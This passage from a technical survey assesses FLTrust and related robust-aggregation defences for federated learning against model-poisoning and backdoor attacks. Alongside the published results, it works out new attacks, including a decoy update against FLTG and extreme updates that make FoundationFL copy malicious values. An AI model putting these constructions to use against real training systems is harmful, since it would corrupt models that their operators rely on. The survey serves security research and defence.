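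If the experiments followed the paper's description, they tested a much weaker rule than FLTrust. The other CIFAR-10 results also suggest this. With 20% of clients malicious, two older attacks raised FLTrust's error to 0.82 and 0.83, while Cao and colleagues measured 0.20 under the Trim attack. Faker's figures are therefore weak evidence about FLTrust, but its general argument still applies to updates, since many different updates make the same angle with the root update.

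As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that the server measure similarity on randomly chosen parameters, so attackers can't know which ones it will use.

### Concentrating the harm in a small part of the network

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, give better evidence because they describe FLTrust's score correctly and repeated each experiment five times. Their method strengthens existing attacks by confining the harm to a small group of connected parameters, called a pill. The rest of the malicious update resembles an honest one. The attacker controls its own clients but knows nothing about the server, including its aggregation rule.

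The table shows FLTrust's error on IID data with 20% of clients malicious, first under the original attack and then with the pill added. Sign flipping reverses an honest update, and the Min-Max attack uses the distances between updates to set how far its malicious update deviates.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.48 |
| Sign flipping | 0.059 → 0.093 | 0.114 → 0.115 | 0.47 → 0.88 |
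| Krum attack | 0.061 → 0.082 | 0.109 → 0.155 | 0.54 → 0.89 |
| Trim attack | 0.065 → 0.109 | 0.109 → 0.576 | 0.50 → 0.87 |
| Min-Max attack | 0.082 → 0.106 | 0.110 → 0.303 | 0.50 → 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the pill ruined models that had withstood the original attacks, because it raised the malicious updates' trust scores. Guo and colleagues found that the original malicious updates were often more than 90° from the root update, so FLTrust gave them no weight. With the pill, they were about as close to the root update as honest updates were, or closer, so FLTrust gave malicious clients at least as much influence as honest ones.

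The results on the other datasets are much less consistent. On MNIST with non-IID data, FLTrust's error with the pill never exceeded 0.08. On Fashion-MNIST, the error stayed below 0.15 when the share of malicious clients was reduced from 20% to 10%. With 100 clients instead of 50, 20% of them malicious, the Trim attack with the pill left the error at 0.10 or 0.11, about the same as without an attack.

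Guo and colleagues also tested FLTrust while the share of malicious clients fell in stages from 20% to 5% during training. Its final error was between 0.10 and 0.12, so any earlier damage did not last once honest clients had more weight.

The published figures are probably close to the worst case for this method. Guo and colleagues tried six versions of the pill and reported the most effective one, but an attacker would not know in advance which version that was. Their CIFAR-10 model was also weak, with an error of 0.48 before any attack. A stronger network had an error of 0.33 without an attack, and pills raised it to between 0.46 and 0.58.

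### Adding distance to the trust score

Guo and colleagues tried to repair FLTrust with a rule they call DSTrust, which divides the cosine by the distance between the client's update and the root update:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c_i}{\lVert g_i - g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

DSTrust is meant to force an attacker to imitate honest updates in both direction and distance. It did not stop the Trim attack with the pill, which produced an error of 0.629 under DSTrust and 0.576 under FLTrust on Fashion-MNIST with IID data. DSTrust did better against the Min-Max attack on IID data, with an error of 0.167 compared with 0.303 for FLTrust, but the two rules were almost equal on non-IID data, at 0.327 and 0.320.

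Geometry explains much of this failure. If an update has the same length as the root update, its distance from the root update depends only on the cosine:

$$\lVert g_i - g_0 \rVert = \lVert g_0 \rVert \sqrt{2 - 2c_i}$$

For such updates the distance adds no information, and dividing by it increases the relative weight of whichever client has the higher cosine. If an honest client has a cosine of 0.4 and a malicious one has 0.6, the malicious client gets 1.5 times the honest client's weight under FLTrust and 1.8 times under DSTrust. Distance adds information only when the updates differ in length, and an attacker can choose the length of its update.

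### Lowering accuracy to a chosen level

An attacker may prefer moderate damage, because an operator who sees a useless model will look for the cause. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that steers the global model towards a chosen accuracy. It uses sliding mode control, an engineering technique that keeps a system on a set course despite disturbances. The attacker sees each new global model and controls 10% of the 50 clients, but does not know the aggregation rule.

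| Dataset | FLTrust's accuracy without attack | Attacker's target | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.70% | 60% | 60.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.70% | 50% | 51.87% |
| MNIST | 97.97% | 85% | 87.94% |
| MNIST | 97.97% | 80% | 77.47% |

Five malicious clients out of 50 therefore brought the model to within three percentage points of each target. FLTrust's limit on the length of updates does not prevent this, because the attacker can move the model slowly.

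The new attack gives the attacker control over how far accuracy falls, but it is not stronger than earlier attacks. In the same experiments, three older attacks lowered FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 50% and 53%, about as low as the new attack's lower target. Cao and colleagues reported a better result for FLTrust even with twice the share of malicious clients.

Pan and colleagues prove that the model reaches the target if the aggregation rule's output is a continuously differentiable function of the malicious updates. FLTrust does not meet this condition because the derivative jumps at 90° from the root update, where clipping sets in. The "guarantee" in the paper's title therefore does not cover FLTrust, and the evidence that the attack works on it is experimental.

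### Backdoors in intrusion detection

The attacks described so far are untargeted. The most careful recent test of FLTrust against backdoors is *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026), which studies intrusion detection, where a classifier labels network traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The malicious clients try to make the model label hostile traffic as benign whenever it carries a trigger, a fixed shift in some of the traffic's measured features. They also try to damage the model in general.

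The federation had ten clients with non-IID data, and two of them were malicious in the main tests. The server had a root dataset of at least 1,024 clean examples that no client had, and it had no information about the trigger. Tusar and Sazid ran every configuration with six random seeds. They also tested RepGuard, their own alternative, which scores each client by how its model behaves on the root dataset.

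These are the average attack success rates with a strong trigger:

| Dataset | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.33 | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On the first dataset, FLTrust repaired the general damage but did not remove the backdoor. Overall accuracy rose from 0.74 under FedAvg to 0.91, and macro-F1, a measure of detection quality that counts every class equally, rose from 0.30 to 0.63. These figures alone would not show an operator that the backdoor remained.

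On the second dataset, the backdoor succeeded less often without a defence than with one. Tusar and Sazid attribute this to the undefended classifier being too poor to learn the backdoor reliably.

On the third dataset, FLTrust lowered the attack's success rate from 1.00 to 0.59. The drop is statistically significant, but part of it may come from a classifier that detects more hostile traffic in general. About 96% of the traffic is benign, and the attacker's chosen label is also "benign". The attack would therefore have a success rate of 1.00 against a classifier that labelled everything benign, even without a backdoor. Such a classifier would have a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the ten classes) of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for FedAvg and 0.23 for FLTrust.

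Trigger strength affected the attack's success more than the choice of defence did. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a weak trigger of magnitude 0.5 succeeded 40% of the time under FedAvg, 23% under FLTrust and 10% under RepGuard. At magnitude 2 and above, the success rate was about 100% under all three. A model learns a strong trigger more easily, so an attacker needs little influence over training to plant it. A strong trigger also changes the traffic more, which might make its use easier to notice.

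The number of malicious clients had a similarly sharp effect on FLTrust. These are the success rates on the same dataset with a trigger of magnitude 1:

| Malicious clients out of 10 | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

FLTrust gave no protection in Tusar and Sazid's test with two malicious clients, or 20% of the total. With the same share of malicious clients, Cao and colleagues had found that the Scaling attack's success rate was at most 0.03. The type of data alone can't explain the difference, because Cao and colleagues also used tabular data, from smartphone sensors, and there the attack's success rate was 0.01 with FLTrust and 0.81 with FedAvg. The two studies also used different triggers, models and lengths of training. Tusar and Sazid trained for only three to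 five rounds, compared with at least 1,000 in the original experiments, so their results may not show how FLTrust would perform after long training.

### RepGuard and the missing trigger

RepGuard compares how models behave rather than their updates. The server trains a model on the root dataset, then runs both that model and each client's model on the same clean examples. A client scores well if its model classifies the examples accurately and is similar to the server's model in its outputs and its internal representation of each class. If up to $f$ of $N$ clients may be malicious, the server keeps the $N - 2f$ highest-scoring clients. Unlike FLTrust, RepGuard therefore needs an estimate of $f$.

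The server then mixes its own root update into the result. Without that step, the success rate of backdoor attacks against RepGuard rose from 0.49 to 0.71. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adding the root update to FLTrust's average made the model worse, but their server had only 100 examples.

RepGuard's advantage over FLTrust was clearest when clients' data differed most, with an attack success rate of 0.48 compared with 0.86 for FLTrust. However, individual runs varied widely, and one of the two significance tests fell just short of the usual threshold. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a pilot with three seeds suggested that an extended version of RepGuard had a large advantage over FLTrust, but the difference was no longer significant with six seeds. Results from a single training run, which are common in this field, should therefore be treated with caution.

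Tusar and Sazid also tested an attacker that knew about RepGuard and tried to make its model behave normally on clean data. Its success rate was 0.39, compared with 0.40 for the standard attack. They acknowledge that more recent attacks are stronger than this one.

RepGuard's most informative experiment gave the server the attacker's exact trigger, which it would not normally have. The server added the trigger to its root examples and penalised any client whose model then changed its answer to "benign". The attack's success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.12, while ordinary detection quality stayed about the same. RepGuard's other checks, like FLTrust's score, use only clean examples, and a backdoored model can behave normally on all of them. An operator can't close this gap by collecting more clean data, because the examples that would expose the backdoor contain a trigger that only the attacker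 knows.

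## Variants of FLTrust

Most variants of FLTrust handle cases where either the root dataset doesn't resemble the clients' data or the operator has no root dataset. Others adapt the rule to systems where the server can't read individual updates, where updates arrive one at a time, or where there is no server.

### A root dataset for each group of clients

*FoggyTrust* divides the clients into groups with similar data, such as keyboard users in the same state. Each group has an intermediate server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset. The clients send their updates to their fog node, which computes a root update and applies FLTrust within the group. The central server then combines the fog nodes' results with an ordinary rule such as FedAvg, without trust scores. Grouping similar clients should give honest ones higher scores, because a root dataset can represent ten similar clients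 better than a hundred varied ones.

The operator trusts every root dataset equally and uses each one for different clients, so this is not quite the hierarchy that Cao and colleagues suggested as future work.

The main experiments used 100 clients in ten groups of ten, sorted by the class that made up half of their data. Each fog node had 100 root examples with the same skew as its clients. The paper also tried two alternatives to FedAvg at the upper level: FedAdam, which adapts the server's step size, and SCAFFOLD, which corrects for clients drifting apart when their data differ. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

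| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust with FedAvg | With FedAdam | With SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| Krum attack | 32.1% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| Trim attack | 32.6% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Scaling attack | 50.4% | 52.1% | 51.7% | 55.6% |

FoggyTrust's gains over FLTrust under the Krum and Trim attacks are large, but the FoggyTrust paper re-ran FLTrust and got far worse results for it than the original experiments did. The two methods were close on easier datasets. Under the Trim attack, FoggyTrust with FedAvg reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 92.0% for FLTrust, and 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 89.5%.

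All three versions did worse than FLTrust under label flipping on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, this is because each fog node scores only ten clients, so a few malicious ones with good scores can do more harm. Some groups also get more malicious clients than others by chance. If 20 malicious clients are spread at random over ten groups of ten, about 11% of groups have four or more.

An attacker who can choose its group has a bigger advantage. Suppose all ten clients in one group are malicious and send the same update. FedAvg gives that fog node a tenth of the total weight, however low the clients' trust scores are. If the same ten clients scored 0.05 under ordinary FLTrust and the other 90 scored 0.4, the ten would together get 1.4% of the total weight. The attack would be easy if the server grouped clients by the location they report.

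FoggyTrust also needs more clean data. With ten fog nodes it used 1,000 root examples, while FLTrust used 100. When 100 examples were divided among the ten fog nodes, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, compared with 95.2% for FLTrust. This drop is not surprising, because each node then had only ten examples, five of them from one class, so at least four of the ten classes were missing. The paper did not test FLTrust with 1,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the grouping and how much from the extra data.

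On the wildlife photographs, with one group for each of the three regions, FoggyTrust reached 60.3% under the Trim attack, compared with 43.0% for FLTrust. It did not beat plain FedAvg there.

### Using the root update only as a filter

Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *FLTG*, keep a single root dataset but reduce its influence on the weights. Their server discards every update whose cosine with the root update is zero or negative, as FLTrust does. It then compares the remaining updates with the previous round's global update and picks the one with the lowest cosine as a reference, $g_{\text{ref}}$. The weight of client $j$ depends on how much its update differs from this reference:

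$$s_j = 1 - \cos(g_{\text{ref}},\, g_j)$$

The server rescales the updates to the length of the root update and averages them with these weights. The first round has no previous global update, so the server uses the ordinary trust scores.

FLTG's reference is the update whose direction differs most from the model's recent movement. FLTG treats this update as the most suspicious, so it gives it a weight of zero and gives little weight to similar updates. A skewed root dataset should do less harm than in FLTrust, because it determines only which updates pass the filter and what length they are scaled to.

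Wen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with IID data, 20% of clients malicious and a root dataset of 100 examples. The table shows accuracy without an attack, accuracy under the adaptive attack, and the success rate of the Scaling attack.

| Bias probability | No attack, FLTrust | No attack, FLTG | Adaptive, FLTrust | Adaptive, FLTG | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Backdoor success, FLTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
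| 0.1 | 95.7% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 95.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 96.1% | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 95.5% | 96.5% | 9.8% | 94.3% | 90.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 95.1% | 96.2% | 9.8% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 35.5% | 92.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

FLTG still worked when one class made up 80% of the root dataset, a level of bias at which FLTrust failed. When the root dataset contained only one class, FLTG learned well without an attack, but its accuracy was below 13% under all five attacks.

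FLTrust did better in this test than in the original one. At a bias probability of 0.6, its accuracy under the Krum attack was 91.0%, compared with 11% (a reported error of 0.89) in Cao and colleagues' test. How much bias FLTrust can tolerate seems to depend heavily on implementation details. FLTrust was the only baseline that Wen and colleagues ran themselves. For the other rules, they rescaled results from the FLTrust paper.

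The FLTG paper reports that FLTG beat FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under the Min-Max attack and withstood a majority of malicious clients. However, FLTG's weights discard useful information. Once an update passes the filter, a cosine similarity of 0.01 with the root update counts as much as one of 0.9.

An attacker could exploit this with a decoy. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and each honest update has a cosine of 0.4 with both the root update and the previous global update. One malicious client sends an update with a cosine of 0.01 with both, so the server picks it as the reference. The other 19 send an update with a cosine of 0.02 that is otherwise the opposite of the decoy. They each get a weight close to 2, while the honest clients, whose updates are nearly perpendicular to the decoy, each get about 1. The 19 clients therefore hold about 32% of the total weight, compared with about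 1% under FLTrust. Wen and colleagues do not report a test of this attack.

FLTG adds little computation for the server, but the server has to keep all the updates until it has found the reference. FLTG also adds a case where the server divides by zero, which happens when only one update passes the filter, because that update is then the reference and its weight is zero.

### Other ways to score clients

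The server can also blend the trust score with a second score that does not depend on the root dataset. For example, it can cluster the updates, assume that the largest cluster is honest, and compute each update's cosine with that cluster's average. Calling this second score $C_i$, the weight becomes

$$\gamma\, TS_i + (1-\gamma)\, C_i$$

The server lowers $\gamma$ in rounds when most trust scores are low, on the assumption that the root dataset is biased. This is reasonable if most clients are honest, because widespread low scores would then be hard to explain any other way. If 60% of clients collude, though, their low trust scores would also lower $\gamma$. The server would then rely most on clustering when it is least reliable, because the colluding clients' updates can form the largest cluster.

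In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) judge clients by loss instead of direction, clustering them with the help of a trusted dataset at the server. Their method needs only the server and one client to be honest, and it does not require knowing how many clients are malicious. They also suggest that a trusted client could temporarily act as the server, which would help a federation whose operator has no data.

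Kritharakis and colleagues report much better results than plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of those rules uses clean data, so this comparison does not show whether loss is a better measure than direction. Guo and colleagues' DSTrust and Tusar and Sazid's RepGuard also change the score, but neither solved its intended problem.

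### Replacing the root dataset with copies of a client's update

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that root datasets are often impractical because a server rarely knows how the clients' data are distributed. Their new method, FoundationFL, uses only the clients' updates. Minghong Fang, who led this work, also helped develop FLTrust.

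The server first builds two artificial vectors: $g_{\max}$, which contains the highest value that any client sent for each parameter, and $g_{\min}$, which contains the lowest. It scores each client by the distance to the nearer of the two:

$$s_i = \min\left(\lVert g_i - g_{\max} \rVert,\; \lVert g_i - g_{\min} \rVert\right)$$

The server selects the update with the highest score, the one furthest from the extremes, and adds copies of it to the clients' updates, by default one copy for every two clients. It then applies the trimmed mean or the median to the enlarged set. The copies make the set more uniform, which makes it harder for attackers to hide among differing honest updates.

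The table shows the highest error under any of six untargeted attacks, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Trimmed mean | FoundationFL with trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Smartphone sensor data | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Purchase | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

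The MNIST errors are close to the 0.05 and 0.06 that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust in a similar setting, but Fang and colleagues did not include FLTrust in their comparison. They also tested FoundationFL under harder conditions. Its error stayed at or below 0.11 when each client had only four of the ten digits, and at or below 0.07 when the server sampled 300 of 1,000 clients per round.

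Unlike FLTrust, FoundationFL cannot withstand a malicious majority. On MNIST, its error was at most 0.12 when 45% of clients were malicious. At 50%, the Krum attack raised the error to 0.27 when FoundationFL used the median and 0.64 when it used the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues consider a share that high unrealistic.

The selection step is also easy to manipulate, because an outlier that has no direct effect on the median can still determine which update the server copies. In the earlier example with one parameter, four honest clients sent 1, 4, 7 and 8 and a malicious one sent −20. The extremes are 8 and −20, and the value furthest from both is 1. The server adds two copies of it, which changes the median from 4 to 1, further from the honest average of 5.

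When the model has many parameters, attackers could get the server to copy their own update. One malicious client would send a very large positive value for every parameter, and another would send a very large negative value. An update's distance to the nearer of these two updates then depends almost entirely on the sum of its entries, and the server selects the update whose sum is closest to zero. The other malicious clients can send a harmful update whose entries sum to exactly zero. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, 28 of them send this update and the server adds 50 copies. The attackers' update then supplies 78 of the 150 values for every parameter, so the median is the value they chose.

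Fang and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the selection step, but one of their tests suggests that this step can choose a bad update. When the server applied the selected update directly, the error was 0.91 under both the Krum and Scaling attacks.

The convergence proof for FoundationFL assumes that the server computes the additional updates from a clean dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. FoundationFL was meant to make such a dataset unnecessary, so the proof does not cover the method as used.

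A server with a little clean data can also try to enlarge it. *GuardFed* (2025), which computes trust scores with server data, tested different amounts of it on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. The amounts ranged from 1% of the overall dataset, all of it collected by hand, to 10%. Accuracy and a measure of fairness between groups both improved as the server's dataset grew.

### Scoring updates the server cannot read

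The basic form of FLTrust is incompatible with secure aggregation, but in principle a system can compute trust scores without revealing the updates. Some steps of the rule are much harder to do on hidden values than others.

A client can hide its update by splitting it between two servers that do not collude. For example, a client whose update is (0.6, 0.8) could send (10, −2) to one server and (−9.4, 2.8) to the other. The two shares add up to the update, but if the client chooses the split at random, neither server learns anything about the update from its own share.

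The inner product with the root update is easy to compute if both servers know the root update. If the root update is (1, 0), the first server gets 10 and the second gets −9.4, which add up to the correct answer, 0.6. Each server can also add up its shares from all the clients. Operations that combine hidden values with each other, or that are not simple sums, require the servers to exchange messages and take much longer.

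| Step in FLTrust | Difficulty with hidden updates | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the update's length | Needs squares, a square root and a division | The client rescales its own update to length 1, and the servers check that the squares add up to 1 |
| Removing negative cosines | Needs a comparison, which is slow on shares | The servers run one comparison per client, or reveal the cosines |
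| Multiplying each update by its score | Multiplies two hidden values for every parameter | The servers reveal the scores, so each can multiply its own share |
| Dividing by the sum of the scores | Needs a division | The servers reveal the weighted total and the sum, then divide |

The length check is essential because a client that sent (60, 80) and claimed a length of 1 would get a score of 60 instead of 0.6. Revealing the scores makes the computation much more efficient, but it also lets the servers see how well each client's data agree with the root dataset, which may be sensitive.

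The system can avoid lengths altogether by keeping only the sign of each entry. All updates with $d$ entries of +1 or −1 have the same length, and if the signs of two such updates differ in $h$ places, their cosine is

$$c = 1 - \frac{2h}{d}$$

If 30% of the signs differ between a client's update and the root update, the cosine of the two sign vectors is 0.4. Counting differing bits is much easier on hidden data than multiplying decimals. But an entry close to zero counts as much as a large one, so an attacker can raise its score by matching the root update's signs on parameters that hardly matter.

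In 2021, Dong, Chen and colleagues published FLOD, a private defence meant to withstand a dishonest majority. *DSFL* (2025) combines two servers with secure aggregation within groups of clients. If servers see only group totals, they can score only whole groups, and an honest client may lose its influence because it shares a group with a malicious one.

### Updates that arrive one at a time

In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so fast clients do not wait for slow ones. FLTrust's weights do not work in this setting, because a single update with a positive trust score always gets a weight of 1. Honest updates also vary more, because slow clients compute theirs from an outdated global model.

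AFLGuard, which Fang, Liu and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses Cao and Lai's distance test and accepts any update whose distance from the root update is at most $\lambda$ times the root update's length. This test doesn't need other clients' updates, but its threshold is hard to set. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments, an honest client's update typically has a cosine of 0.4 with the root update. The distance between two such updates is at least 0.92 times the root update's length, and 1.10 times if they are equally long. An operator who sets $\lambda$ to 1.1 to admit such clients also admits updates that point in exactly the opposite direction from the root update, if they are at most a tenth as long. FLTrust would give those updates a score of zero. A $\lambda$ of 1.1 is also too high for AFLGuard's convergence bound.

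*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) presents Catalyst, which needs no server data. Catalyst adapts FLAME, a defence that clusters the clients' updates, to asynchronous training. It needs at least $2f+1$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so with 100 clients it can tolerate at most 49.

### Training without a server

In decentralised federated learning, each client trains its own model and exchanges it directly with a few neighbours. No single party can supply a root dataset for everyone. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose BALANCE, in which every client uses its own model as the reference. After local training, client $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model only if

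$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert w_i \rVert$$

where $t$ is the current round and $T$ is the total number of rounds. With the paper's settings of $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the permitted distance falls from 30% of the length of the client's model at the start to 11% at the end, because honest models should become more alike. The client averages the models it accepts, then takes the midpoint between that average and its own model.

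Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE on MNIST with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Each client had ten neighbours, and one digit made up most of its data. They report the highest error of any honest client, which is a stricter measure than the average. BALANCE's error was 0.10 without an attack and at most 0.11 under each of seven attacks. When clients trained alone, the highest error was 0.29, so exchanging models helped. According to the paper, BALANCE also withstood an attack designed against it when 80% of clients were malicious.

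Fang and colleagues adapted FLTrust to the same setting by replacing the root update with each client's own model. The adapted version had an error of 0.88 under the Trim attack, and a backdoor succeeded 73% of the time. They attribute this to one client's data not representing everyone's, so the client assigns low trust to honest neighbours.

Their adaptation of FLTrust may also explain the result. Like the rule Wang and colleagues describe in their work on Faker, it compares whole models instead of updates, so it probably filters out very little. It also gives every model with a positive cosine the same weight. The result is therefore poor evidence about FLTrust's actual score.

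BALANCE comes with convergence theorems for both strongly convex losses and neural networks, but with the settings used in the experiments they promise very little. The theorems assume that an honest client's gradient is never longer than some number $\rho$ and its model never longer than $\psi$. The average squared length of the gradient is then at most $\rho^2$, whatever the attackers do. For neural networks, the theorem's own bound on this average includes the term

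$$\frac{4\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\eta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight a client gives its own model and $\eta$ is the learning rate. On MNIST, with $\gamma = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.0003$, this term alone is $2{,}000\,\psi/\rho$ times as large as $\rho^2$. The theorem can therefore improve on its own assumption only if $\rho$ is more than 2,000 times $\psi$. The theorems also assume IID data and a network in which the honest clients remain connected after all the malicious ones are removed.

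BALANCE sends no more data than ordinary decentralised averaging, but a client with very little data has a poor reference. The operator also has to choose $\gamma$ and $\kappa$. Clients accept malicious models if $\gamma$ is too large and reject honest ones if $\kappa$ is too large.

### Which weaknesses remain

FoggyTrust and FLTG make progress on the problem of an unrepresentative root dataset. FLTG is more practical for an operator who has only 100 clean examples, but its weights need testing against attackers who know how it chooses the reference. FoggyTrust suits cases where the groups are easy to identify, clients cannot choose their own group, and the operator can collect a full root dataset for each group.

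Methods that need no clean data, such as FoundationFL and Catalyst, require an honest majority. BALANCE is a partial exception, because each honest client can rely on its own data. These methods may still suit an operator who cannot collect a root dataset and expects few attackers. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, two newer backdoor attacks, DBA and Neurotoxin, succeeded at most 3% of the time against FoundationFL, compared with at least 96% against the trimmed mean.

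Variants that judge updates with clean examples share FLTrust's difficulty with backdoors, and a root dataset that better matches the clients' data does not necessarily help. FoggyTrust gave each fog node a root dataset closer to its own clients' data, but with FedAvg at the upper level, the Scaling attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.6% to 3.7%. With SCAFFOLD, it fell to 0.1%, so how the groups of clients are combined may matter more here than the root datasets.

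Encrypting the updates does not make the trust score harder to manipulate, and an operator who cannot inspect what each client sent would have more trouble investigating an attack.
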